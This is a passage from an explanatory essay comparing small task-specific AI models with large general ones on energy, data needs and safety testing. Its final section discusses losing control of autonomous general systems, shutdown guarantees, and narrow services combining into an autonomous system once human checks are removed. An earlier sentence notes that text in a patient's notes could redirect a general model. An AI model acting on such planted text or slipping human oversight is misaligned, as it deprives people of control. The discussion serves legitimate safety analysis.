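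When the task was to keep a running total, always choosing the largest model typically used four times as much energy as choosing the best model for each task length. Always choosing the smallest used three and a half times as much over the lengths that model could manage, and it completed no task of more than 32 steps. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, also used about as much energy per step as a model from the same family nearly three times its size.

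Siraj and Barbati observed 88 points at which one model overtook another in energy use. For 72 of them, the formula's prediction fell within the 95% confidence interval around the observed crossover. This is encouraging, but they took the reliability figures from the same runs they used to check the predictions, so the test shows that the formula describes the existing data but doesn't yet show that it can forecast new results. The curves for some pairs of models also crossed more than once, mostly where the two were nearly tied. The pilot included no commercial frontier models, so its results can't be used to determine when such a model would overtake a small one.

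Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, found a similar reversal when they kept the number of parameters the same and stored each one less precisely. Storing parameters in about 4 bits instead of 8 saved 6 to 16% of the energy per token on average. But on some of their 29 tasks, the compressed model needed so many more tokens that it used more energy per completed task, up to 3.5 times as much. Across these tasks, the extra tokens came from incorrect tool calls, repeats of tests that had already passed, and wrong answers that wasted whole attempts.

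In one of these tasks, the agent had to query a business database. Both versions succeeded ten times out of ten, but the compressed one used 29% more energy overall because it wrote 59% more tokens, which outweighed its 14% energy saving per token. A model that uses less energy per token can therefore use more per task, even if it never fails. Abkin and colleagues note that Anthropic gave developers the same advice about money in September 2026, telling them to measure the cost per task because it can differ greatly between models with equal prices per token.

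When a hospital scores a patient for pneumonia, the model reads one set of notes in one or a few steps, so a small model's errors have little chance to multiply. The energy argument for small models is strongest for short tasks like this and weakest for an agent that spends hours on a software project.

### An estimate for the whole world

How much energy could people save if everyone switched to smaller models where these were nearly as good? da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025), in *Small is Sufficient*, estimate 27.8% of the energy used to run AI models, or 31.9 terawatt-hours in 2025. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) They calculated this in five steps:

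1. For each of 14 kinds of task, such as translation and speech recognition, they chose an efficient model. This was the one with the highest test score per parameter among those within 5% of the best score. Where no smaller model came that close, they accepted a larger drop, of up to 18.2%.
2. They estimated how much people use each model from its monthly downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. For models that run only on their owners' servers, they used visits to the owners' websites.
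3. They measured the energy that some of the models used per request. For the others they estimated it from the number of parameters.
4. They moved all use of models larger than the efficient one to the efficient one and added up the savings, giving more weight to kinds of task with more downloads.
5. They applied the resulting percentage to other researchers' estimates of the energy that AI uses in data centres.

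The average test score rose by 4% in this exercise because some popular models are both larger and worse than the efficient ones. Part of the saving therefore comes from replacing outdated models, which can be done without losing performance. The savings ranged from 1% for some kinds of task to 98% for others.

The total is much less certain than its decimal places make it look. A downloaded model may serve millions of requests or none, and developers download old models such as GPT-2 and BERT very often. The best text generator in the comparison was Qwen2-72B, which newer models overtook long ago. Yang and Armour found that the most important factor was that some models write far more than others to do the same job. Da Silva Barros and colleagues could not detect this because they measured the energy of text generation by requesting a story of fixed length. Hardware also changes quickly,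 and *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) calls energy per token a "moving target". Today's saving could be larger, because people could also switch off reasoning they don't need, or smaller, because some large models now use only a small share of their parameters at a time.

Even if the estimate is right, the saving is modest compared with data centres' total electricity use. The International Energy Agency put that use worldwide at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to Yang and Armour, and about 485 in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). Saving 31.9 terawatt-hours would have cut the 2025 figure by between 6 and 7%. On these figures, use grew by more than twice that amount in one year, so switching to smaller models everywhere would have delayed the rise by less than six months.

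### What the estimates leave out

Most of these comparisons count only the energy used to run a model, but training can account for much of the rest of a model's energy use. Luccioni and colleagues cite reports that running models accounted for about 60% of Google's energy use for machine learning, but only a third of the carbon footprint of Meta's machine learning.

Whether counting training energy favours the large model depends on how many requests each model answers. Training BLOOMz-7B took about 59,000 kilowatt-hours, as much as answering 593 million requests. For a general model that answers a hundred billion requests, training adds almost nothing to the energy used per request. A hospital that builds its own model spreads the training energy over far fewer requests. Training BLOOMz-560M to follow instructions, for example, took 543 kilowatt-hours on top of its original training. Using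 it instead of BLOOMz-7B saves about 0.05 kilowatt-hours per thousand requests, so it would have to answer about 11 million requests to save the energy used in that extra training.

Adapting an existing model to one narrow task can take far less energy than training a new one. Belcak and colleagues say that a small language model can be adapted in a few hours on a graphics chip. If that uses 3 kilowatt-hours and each request then saves 0.05 watt-hours, the savings equal the energy used after 60,000 requests. A large hospital might make that many, but a village surgery would not. The hospital can reasonably ignore the energy and money used to train a general model that already exists, since one more customer doesn't change those amounts. But customers' combined spending encourages developers to train the next model.

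Using less energy saves little money, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Yang and Armour found that graphics hardware costing $24,000 to $34,000 would use only $500 to $1,700 of electricity a year, even if it ran nonstop. If a hospital buys $30,000 worth of hardware, keeps it for five years and scores 5,000 patients a year, the hardware alone costs $1.20 per patient, however efficient the model is.

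A large provider can also keep its chips busier. A chip that answers many requests at once shares much of the work among them, and Yang and Armour cite evidence that this can change the energy per token severalfold. They measured their own models under heavy load, so their figures would be too low for a hospital server that handles one patient every ten minutes. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to keep a specialised model's server fully used and that savings estimates often leave out the cost of staff. They think falling infrastructure costs may still favour small models, but accept that "the jury is still out".

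In the procedure they recommend for moving an agent to small models, engineers record the agent's calls, remove personal information, sort the calls into types, choose a model for each type and train it, typically on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The engineers then repeat parts of this as people's needs change. If each model takes two weeks of an engineer's time a year, a company with 20 models needs 40 weeks of work, and the salary for that could easily exceed the savings on computing. A single general model needs upkeep too, because its provider may change or withdraw it and customers then have to test their systems again, but they have only one model to track.

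These costs are much lower for the simplest models, since CURB-65 needs only pen and paper and Vera Zúñiga's system can run on a laptop. It is expensive, however, for an organisation to train and host a set of mid-sized specialised neural networks that are too large for its ordinary computers and used too little to keep dedicated ones busy.

### When savings lead to more use

When a technology becomes more efficient and therefore cheaper to use, people tend to use it more, which economists call a rebound effect. In the extreme case, known as the Jevons paradox, total resource use ends up higher than before the improvement. Varoquaux and colleagues see this pattern in AI. In 2012, the image classifier AlexNet showed that a few graphics chips could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors. This could have made AI research cheap, but developers instead trained ever larger models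 on ever more graphics chips.

The history shows that a rebound can happen, but Varoquaux and colleagues do not estimate its size for small models today. If everyone used 27.8% less energy per request, the number of requests would have to rise by about 39% (1/0.722 − 1) to cancel the saving. If small models cut energy per request to a tenth, requests would have to rise tenfold.

Whether cheaper tasks lead to enough extra use to cancel the saving depends on what limits use. The number of people with pneumonia doesn't depend on the price of a pneumonia score, so a hospital that switches to a small model probably keeps nearly all of the saving. A company that can now afford to summarise every email, whether or not anyone reads the summaries, may lose much of it. For this reason, Siraj and Barbati don't claim that savings per task will reduce total energy use.

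A rebound, in which people use AI more because it is cheaper, weakens the environmental reason for small models much more than the financial one. A company that summarises ten times as many emails for the same money presumably wanted the extra summaries. But if the extra use consumes all the energy saved, there is none of the environmental benefit that advocates of small models promised.

### Who pays?

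A company that spends too much of its own money on a large model mostly harms itself. That may be foolish, but it is hard to see as a moral failing. The case is different for a public hospital, because the money it wastes cannot pay for patients' treatment.

AI's emissions and pressure on electricity grids fall largely on people who had no say in the choice of model. This harm gives people a moral reason to use less energy even when their own bills are low. Varoquaux and colleagues note that data centres already strain the US grid, and that in 2024 Microsoft and Google both announced they would miss their environmental targets because of AI's demand for energy. Electricity prices don't yet include the full cost of this harm. If they did, whoever chose the model would pay for it, and the moral reason would largely become a financial one.

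However, that reason is about emissions, which depend on the source of the electricity as well as the amount. If a small model in a hospital basement uses half as much energy as a large one in a distant data centre, but its electricity is three times as carbon-intensive, the small model causes more emissions.

Saving energy is also a weak reason for most individual people or organisations to choose a smaller model. If a hospital made 10,000 requests a year, and each caused the emissions that Luccioni and colleagues measured when BLOOMz-7B classified texts as positive or negative, the total would be about 47 grams, as much as an average petrol car emits in 200 metres. Current models that reason at length can use far more energy. Yang and Armour compared models that solved over 80% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and found that a correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours,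 depending on the model. If the electricity had the carbon intensity that Luccioni and colleagues give for their data centre in Oregon, 10,000 correct answers from the most efficient of these models would cause the same emissions as driving about 18 kilometres, and 10,000 from the least efficient would match about 610 kilometres.

So even in an extreme case, the hospital's choice makes a difference equivalent to about 370 miles of driving a year. That is a reason to choose the more economical model when both do the job equally well, but a poor reason to accept even one more patient a year being sent home with dangerous pneumonia.

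The companies that run the largest services have a much stronger reason to prefer smaller models. A provider that answers a billion requests a day and saves one watt-hour on each would save 365 million kilowatt-hours a year, or about 109,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide at the same carbon intensity. The provider often decides which model answers a request and how long that model reasons before answering, and customers may never know about these decisions.

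## Why should it matter how much data a model needs?

The amount of data a model needs matters most when data is scarce. A hospital that knows of only 60 patients with a disease, for example, cannot collect 5,000 examples, whatever its budget. But scarcity is often a reason to choose a large general model, which may need few new examples because it has already been trained on millions of others. The moral objections to large datasets depend more on where the data came from, and on whether anyone can check it, than on the amount.

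### Two ways to count

Suppose a hospital wants a model that finds tumours in scans. It could train a small model from scratch on 5,000 labelled scans, or take a general imaging model that a company trained on a million scans and adapt it with 100 of its own. The general model needs a fiftieth as many scans for the new task, but about 200 times as many in total, counting those the company used.

The company trains its model only once, though. If people adapt it to *m* different tasks, they and the company use 1,000,000 + 100*m* scans in all, compared with 5,000*m* for separate small models. On these invented figures, the general model needs less data in total after

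*m* = 1,000,000 / (5,000 − 100) ≈ 204

tasks. A general model that many people adapt can therefore be economical by both measures.

Baxter and Germani treat data efficiency and reuse as separate values because a researcher could achieve either without the other, but they find that the two nearly always go together in medical imaging. A hospital that adapts a model with only 100 scans depends heavily on data it didn't choose. In Baxter and Germani's experience, most general imaging models are trained on one dataset from one centre, and people who adapt them usually find that the models represent some groups of patients worse than others. Methods for correcting such biases tend to work better when they can change more of the model, which reduces the benefit of adapting it only slightly.

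A general model may also appear to learn from a few examples when it has already seen the answers in training. Rezaee describes work by Bordt and colleagues in which some impressive results from language models on small tables could not be distinguished from memorization of the test data.

### A general model trained on invented tables

TabPFN is a general model that fills in a missing column of a table, such as whether each patient will survive. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it without any real data:

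1. A program draws a random network of causes and effects. It feeds in random numbers and passes them along the connections, each of which transforms them, for instance with a small decision tree, and adds noise. The values at some points in the network become the columns of a table, and the value at another point becomes the outcome to predict.
2. The program repeats this about 100 million times, varying the size and difficulty of the tables and leaving gaps in some of them.
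3. In each table it hides some of the outcomes, and a transformer learns to predict them from the rest of the table.
4. The trained model can then take a real table, such as 500 patients with known outcomes and one without, and predict the missing outcome in a single pass. Its parameters stay the same.

The model approximates a Bayesian prediction. It predicts roughly what a person would if they first expected real tables to resemble the invented ones, then revised that expectation after seeing the data on the 500 patients.

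TabPFN was trained on a hundred million tables, which is a vast amount of data, but the training took only two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. The trained model needs little data for a new task. With half the rows of a real table, it predicted as well as CatBoost did with all of them. CatBoost is a leading method for building collections of decision trees.

Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with tuned tree models on 29 classification datasets of up to 10,000 rows. After tuning, TabPFN averaged 0.952 and CatBoost, a tree model, averaged 0.822. The scoring exaggerates the gap because it sets the best result on each dataset to 1 and the worst to 0. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports averages over 49 datasets of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost, another tree model. TabPFN doesn't need tuning, and it took 2.8 seconds to beat methods that had been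 tuned for four hours. But once CatBoost has been trained on a table, it makes each new prediction about a thousand times faster than TabPFN.

The advantage shrinks or disappears on larger tables. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that a later version, TabPFN-3, scored slightly higher than XGBoost on diabetes and heart disease datasets, though the difference was within the margin of error. TabPFN-3 scored clearly lower than XGBoost on MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792), two large collections of intensive-care records.

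In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN on 12 medical tasks with 788 to 139,528 patients each. The best conventional method beat it on ten of them, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUC, and typically ran more than five times as fast. The comparison is slightly unfair to TabPFN, since it was compared on each task with whichever of 12 methods did best.

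Prior Labs, TabPFN's developer, has since released an improved version, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). It ranks first overall on seven collections of tests, although carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do better on the largest tables. The new version has 220 million parameters, up from 26 million in the first, and commercial use requires a paid licence. A hospital with 300 patients' records has good reason to try TabPFN, but one with 300,000 would probably do as well or better with trees.

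### Consent, privacy and checking the data

Developers of image models have often relied on datasets from LAION, a German non-profit. One of these contains over 5.85 billion links to online images, each paired with accompanying text, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. Nobody asked most of the people who made these images or appear in them for permission to use them.

The photographer Robert Kneschke found some of his pictures in the dataset and asked LAION to remove them. LAION replied that it had only links, and he sued. TechnoLlama's *LAION wins copyright infringement lawsuit in German court* recounts that LAION did not deny making a copy while compiling the dataset, but relied on exceptions in copyright law. LAION won, and won again in December 2025 at the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg. According to the law firm Freshfields, the court found that exceptions for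 text and data mining covered the copying, and that the photographer's opt-out did not count because it was not machine-readable. *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals* (Preiss, 2025) reports that Kneschke has appealed to Germany's highest court.

The courts are deciding whether LAION broke the law, but someone can have a moral complaint even if the copying was lawful. The agency that sold Kneschke's photograph prohibited automatic downloading in a notice on its website, and that objection counts even though only people could read it. However, one photograph among billions makes almost no difference to a model, and requiring everyone's permission would prevent much useful research. The complaint is strongest when the model competes with the people whose work was used to train it.

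The dataset also shows how hard it is to check so much material. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that it included links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew it, and in August 2024 released a new version after using child-protection organisations' lists of known material to find and remove 2,236 such links, about one in 2.6 million. A person looking at one image a second, without a break, would need 185 years to see the whole dataset and would come across one of these links about once a month. Software can check every link against a list much faster, but it will miss anything that is not on the list.

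How well outsiders can check a dataset depends on whether it is public as well as on its size. The Stanford researchers could examine LAION's dataset because LAION had published it. Outsiders cannot inspect a company's secret dataset, even if it is a thousand times smaller. A hospital that wants to know what went into a model may learn more about a large public dataset than about a small private one.

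Using synthetic data avoids some of these objections. Hollmann and colleagues say they used invented tables partly to avoid problems with privacy and copyright, and to keep test data out of the training data. But developers who start with synthetic data still have a reason to go back to real data. In *Real-TabPFN*, Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025) trained TabPFN further on real tables and substantially improved its performance on 29 datasets. The objections also still apply if the synthetic data comes from a model trained on copied work. If developers trained a language model on books without permission, a second model trained on its output benefits from those books too.

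Using licensed or public-domain material can resolve the copyright question but leaves others open. A photo agency can license a picture without asking the person in it, and ten billion images are just as hard to check when they are licensed.

Using less data means involving fewer people, but it can increase the risk to each of them. If a hospital publishes the average age of ten patients, anyone who knows nine of the ages can work out the tenth, which nobody could do with ten million patients. Similarly, one branch of a decision tree may describe a single patient with a rare disease, so publishing the tree to help people understand it may reveal that patient's diagnosis. A small model trained on a clinic's HIV records can therefore raise more serious privacy concerns than a huge one trained on invented tables.

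Using a general model doesn't avoid this risk, because TabPFN needs the hospital's own table to make predictions. If the hospital uses Prior Labs' online service, the records leave the hospital, though the company also sells versions that customers can run on their own computers.

### When there are few examples

For rare diseases, languages with few speakers and specialised laboratories, a model that needs many new examples may be impossible to build. There is little evidence on which method works best for rare diseases. Shaktah and colleagues' comparison included cardiac amyloidosis, a heart condition, and osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, and boosted trees were the best conventional method for both. But even their smallest dataset had 788 patients, so the results do not show which method to use with only 60 patients.

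Many languages have little text available for training a model. BabyBabelLM is a collection of text suitable for children in more than 45 languages. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that it has 100 million words for some languages but only 10 million or 1 million for others. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a model for Quebec French trained from scratch on at most 100 million words. Given pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, the model preferred the correct one 86% of the time. Answering questions takes much more than recognising correct grammar, however, and a language with 1 million words of text has only a hundredth of what this model was allowed.

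Cell biologists often need software to outline every cell in a microscope image. The usual approach is to adapt a large model that a company trained on ordinary photographs. In *UCell*, Kuang, Scalon and Yu (2026) trained a small model on microscope images alone. Its core has only two layers, but the model runs each image's data through them 21 times, so it can do more computation without more parameters.

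The larger version of UCell has about 26 million parameters. Kuang and colleagues compared it with Cellpose-SAM, which has 308 million, on new images from the four datasets they had used to train UCell. On three of the datasets, the models' F1 scores differed by about a percentage point or less, and UCell scored higher on one of the three. On the fourth, UCell scored 90% and Cellpose-SAM 75%, but Cellpose-SAM had not been trained on all of that dataset.

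UCell needed much less training data than its rivals, only 7,629 images, but people had to outline about 2.3 million cells in those images. Another laboratory adapting the model would have much less labelling to do. On one unfamiliar set of images, the smaller version of UCell scored 12% at first and 88% after further training on four labelled images. Kuang and colleagues didn't adapt the larger models in the same way, so a large model might have improved as much. Still, UCell shows that a model can be efficient by both measures and match one over ten times its size, at least on a narrow task.

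Another way to save labour is to choose carefully which examples people label, which researchers call active learning. Communications of the ACM's *The Case for Compact AI* describes BareLogic, a simple program that looks for good solutions to problems in software engineering, such as which settings make a program run fastest. Listing the possible settings is cheap, but testing, or "labelling", each one takes time. The program works as follows:

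1. It labels four examples at random.
2. It ranks the labelled examples by how close they come to the ideal result and divides them into a group of the best and a group of the rest.
3. It estimates how typical each unlabelled example *x* is of either group, and picks the one with the highest value of log P(*x* | best) − log P(*x* | rest).
4. It labels that example and returns to the second step, until it has used up its allowance of labels.

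In tests on 63 problems, 8 labels were enough to get 62% of the best possible improvement, 16 to get nearly 80%, and 32 to get almost 90%. Another 32 labels added hardly anything. If a typical setting takes 10 seconds and the best takes 2, then 90% of the improvement means finding one that takes 2.8 seconds. Running all the tests 20 times took three minutes on a laptop.

BareLogic reduces the need for labels rather than data, since it can look through thousands of unlabelled examples before choosing one to label. The article also attributes the results to the fact that a great many software settings lead to only a few different outcomes. Patients may vary more, and a hospital needs a reasonable prediction for every patient, whereas the program only has to find one very good setting. The figures support trying active learning first on similar software problems, but they do not include a comparison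 with a language model on the same 63 problems.

### Does learning from little data show better generalisation?

Some people value data efficiency as a sign of intelligence. Kuang and colleagues call reliance on enormous datasets a "crutch" that makes up for models' poor ability to generalise from a few examples, which people can do. The best-known version of this idea is in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differed from that experience. Chollet considers skill alone weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

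Chollet's definition therefore counts both kinds of data. TabPFN learns a new table from a few hundred rows, but only after training on 100 million others, so it may be well prepared rather than intelligent. This distinction matters to a scientist studying intelligence, but a hospital that wants good predictions has less reason to care about it, unless efficient learners also cope better with situations they weren't prepared for.

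Large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as people and still do worse on many tests, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how well language models can learn from roughly as much language as a child hears. Competitors may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. Since 2025, their models may train on the same text no more than about ten times.

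Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report modest progress in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. In the 100-million-word category, the winner on language tasks scored 58.4, while a model based on the previous year's winner scored 63.0. In the 10-million-word category, the winner scored 58.3, compared with 57.3 for that earlier design. Some models trained on 100 million words were about as good as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but they fell well short of both Llama and people on broader tests of understanding.

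The 2026 competition added a category covering English, Dutch and Chinese. By May, the best score in that category on pairs of English sentences was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job*. In September, Bazin and colleagues concluded from a review of the research that models trained on realistic amounts of language are still generally worse than people at syntax. Making the training text more like what children hear helps only sometimes. The comparison also favors the models, because they can read the same sentence ten times.

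The competition also sets no limit on computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. The comparison with children is unfair to the models in one respect, because children also see and touch the things people talk about.

The competition has also exposed a conflict between the two ways of counting data, since a language model may need a lot of training data before it can learn new tasks from very little. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing the models with prompts alone, instead of training them further on each task, but concluded that models trained on so little text do not reliably develop the ability to learn from a prompt. They cite evidence that the necessary mechanism develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

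A model that learns from few examples must generalise to similar cases, but it may still fail on different ones. *Beyond IID* (2026), some of whose authors work at Prior Labs, compared 11 methods on 142 datasets. General table models such as TabPFN excelled on small tables when the test cases resembled the training cases, but conventional methods did better when the test cases came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 has caught up with the best conventional methods on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but not overtaken them. UCell also did badly on unfamiliar images, scoring 12%, the lowest of the five models tested, although none exceeded 28%.

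### Are efficient learners easier to understand?

So far, data-efficient models have not proved easier to understand in general. TabPFN became more accurate as it grew to 220 million parameters, and nobody can follow its calculations by reading them. Hollmann and colleagues explain its predictions after the fact by estimating how much each column contributed. Shaktah and colleagues think collections of decision trees often remain easier to audit, because analysts have established methods for auditing them. When they compared explanations for the amyloidosis task, TabPFN and the conventional models typically shared 7 to 10 of their 20 most important columns.

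Kuang and colleagues hope that small models will help researchers better understand how such models work, because researchers can run more experiments on them. That is plausible, but UCell still has millions of parameters, and running the data through the same layers 21 times does not make the calculation easy to follow.

BareLogic is the exception, since it produces a small decision tree that a person can read. The tree is readable because it is short, and an analyst could build an equally short one from a million examples. The small number of labels has a separate benefit, which is that an engineer can look at all 32 labelled examples the tree was built from and question any that seem wrong.

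## Is a model built for one task safer than a general one?

A model built for one task is usually easier to test than a general one, and there are fewer ways to misuse it. But it can still fail on unfamiliar cases, and its one task may itself be dangerous. An organization such as a hospital can also restrict a general model to a single job. Safety usually depends more on how much a system can do without a person's approval than on how many tasks it can do, and the system's size matters little in itself.

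### The testing argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in 2024 that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several large companies aim to build and which usually means a system that equals or surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. They call the systems that companies have built in pursuit of it "unscoped and thus unsafe", as Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, reports. Their argument has four steps:

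1. Engineers find out whether a product is safe by testing it under the conditions in which people will use it.
2. They can work out those conditions only if they know what the product is for.
3. A system meant for any task is not for anything in particular.
4. So engineers cannot design suitable tests for it, and nobody can say what people should or should not use it for.

A model's safety is easier to test when its intended use is narrow. Suppose a hospital tries a model on *n* of its patients, chosen at random, and sees no dangerous mistakes. If the model makes such mistakes at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, so 3,000 patients without a dangerous mistake are good evidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, but only for patients like those in the trial. A system meant for everything has no such population to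 sample from, and testing a thousand separate uses this thoroughly would take 3 million cases.

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf makes a similar argument in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf uses an idea from work on self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. General models have no defined domain, and Khlaaf thinks this has made their safety "intractable" to evaluate.

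According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Gebru and Torres give the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. The example supports the argument only in part, because summarising papers is a definite task, and Meta could have tested Galactica on it more thoroughly before releasing it.

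Gebru and Torres argue separately that the drive to build AGI grew out of the eugenics movement by way of transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to transcend human limits. Whether engineers can test a general model does not depend on whether they are right about this. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, warn that critics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating it as a more uniform goal than it is. Some definitions concern paid work, for example, while others require a machine that can make coffee in an unfamiliar home. The testing argument applies in full only to a system offered for any use at all.

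Some models built for one task are also hard to test thoroughly. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every possible driving situation, although driving is a single task. According to *Safe AI* (2022), the main reason to use AI is to deal with situations that engineers cannot fully describe in advance. Chess is also a single task, but its rules determine every position that can arise. How well engineers can test a model therefore depends on the variety of situations it will meet as well as the number of tasks it performs.

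### Testing a general model for one use

The main reply to the testing argument is Khlaaf's own solution, which is to assess the risks of a general model separately for each intended use. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular design of aircraft against requirements for that type, and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. Assessors would define the conditions of use, list what could go wrong for each group of people involved, and rate each hazard by its probability and severity. They would then change the system to reduce the worst risks and repeat the assessment.

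A hospital can test a general model on its own patients, much as Vera Zúñiga tested one on medical scores. If the model does well, the testing argument gives the hospital little reason to reject it. But the developer sells the model for countless uses and leaves most of the testing to customers, who may not do it.

However, more can go wrong with a general model after the trial. Staff who use it for pneumonia scores may start asking it about drug doses, a use nobody has tested. The provider may replace it with a new version, and the hospital would then have to repeat the trial. A general model follows written instructions, so a sentence in a patient's notes could change what it does. This cannot happen when a nurse adds up five points. The hospital can reduce these risks by putting ordinary code between the model and everything else, as Vera Zúñiga's system does.

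Khlaaf calls estimating the probability of each hazard an open problem, because designers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. This is just as true of a specialised neural network. One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier that may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data represented some groups badly. Its clear purpose did not ensure that anyone had checked it on all the people it was for.

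### Unfamiliar cases

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* reports that organisations predicting crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment still mostly use decades-old statistical methods with a few inputs. It gives safety as a major reason, because people find it hard to anticipate every situation a complex model will encounter. But narrow models can also fail badly in new conditions. The essay's example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool, made by the medical software company Epic, seemed accurate in internal tests. When University of Michigan researchers tried it on their own hospital's patients in 2021, it missed about two-thirds of those with sepsis.

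A specialised model may give no sign that an input is unlike its training data. A network that can only label pictures as harmless or cancerous moles will give one of those labels to a photograph of a coin. A general model that accepts images would probably recognise the coin.

Broad knowledge can also help in less absurd cases. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) notes that fairly small systems can drive a car with reasonable reliability but need extensive knowledge of the world to be safe enough. A driver who knows about children, for instance, slows down when a ball rolls into the road. In Vera Zúñiga's test, the frontier model was more accurate than the code-based system on messy notes.

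However, broad training does not always help with unfamiliar data. General models for tabular data had no advantage over conventional methods on groups absent from the training data, and both large and small models did badly on unfamiliar microscope images. Broad training probably helps when it covers what is unusual about the new case. Training on images of coins and children, for example, does not help a model outline a kind of cell that was not in its training data.

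A definite purpose makes it easier to refuse unsuitable cases. A hospital can program a pneumonia system for adults to pass every patient under 18 to a doctor. Setting such limits is harder for complex systems, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes calculating them from data instead of having experts write them. The hospital should also include unusual cases in its trial, because neither single-task nor general models are reliably better at them.

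### Aguirre's case for limited tools

Aguirre, a physicist, wants governments to prevent companies from building systems that match or exceed the most capable people in autonomy (acting independently), generality (doing many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well) all at once. He thinks people are so effective because they combine all three, and that a machine that did the same could replace them entirely. He does not object to general models that lack this combination.

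Aguirre gives several reasons for stopping short of that. Such systems would concentrate power in a few companies, make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction, and increase the risk of war between countries that feared falling behind. People would also lose control of systems they could neither understand nor predict. He thinks many of these dangers would remain even if engineers learned to make the systems do what people want. He supports these forecasts with arguments rather than experiments.

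What he would permit is "Tool AI", and he groups it by how many of the three properties a system has:

- Systems with one of them worry him least. His examples are a program that bids in auctions, which is autonomous; a small language model, which is general; and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go extremely well.
- Systems with two of them would be allowed but would need much more care. An example is a highly intelligent general "oracle" that only answers questions.
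- Systems with all three at a high level would be off limits, at least until people knew how to control them.

To enforce this, Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computation that developers use to train and run models. Developers of systems with all three properties would also be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive.

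Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as the language model GPT-4. He accepts that some cures would come later, and calls this "a real cost", but argues that people can still build more powerful systems later, whereas they may be unable to undo a disaster. That is a good reason to wait if a disaster is reasonably likely, but it weakens as the wait gets longer, because people who die of a disease in the meantime never benefit from the cure.

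When a tool acts autonomously, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. It would take about 3 million trials without a failure to show by tests alone that failures are rarer than one in a million, so he hopes for mathematical proofs, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no algorithm can determine in advance, for every general system, whether it will still be safe after it modifies itself, though people can verify such a system at a single moment. This result does not rule out a proof about one particular system, and it matters less for a model whose parameters stay fixed during use.

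Keeping the three properties apart may be harder than Aguirre's groups suggest. He admits that developers who greatly increase one tend to increase the others, and that a very capable general model may be easy to make autonomous. A programmer can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it repeatedly, so whether a model is a tool in Aguirre's sense depends largely on what people connect it to. In March 2025, when Aguirre wrote, autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, but general models now regularly carry out long jobs as agents.

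### General systems made of narrow parts

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of specialised systems that each do a limited task. Some of them would develop new services when people needed them. Together the systems could do what a single general agent could, but none would need broad goals of its own. Aguirre likes the idea because people could monitor what passes between the systems. He would accept some opaque systems, as long as none came close to AGI.

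Drexler's model shows that narrow services can make up a very broad system, so testing each service separately is not enough. If a company tests 20 services this way and lets users run any three different ones in sequence, it leaves 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 sequences untested. A person could check the result of each step, but this takes time, so companies have a financial reason to remove the checks. Without these checks, a collection of narrow services could become the kind of autonomous general system that Aguirre wants to prevent.

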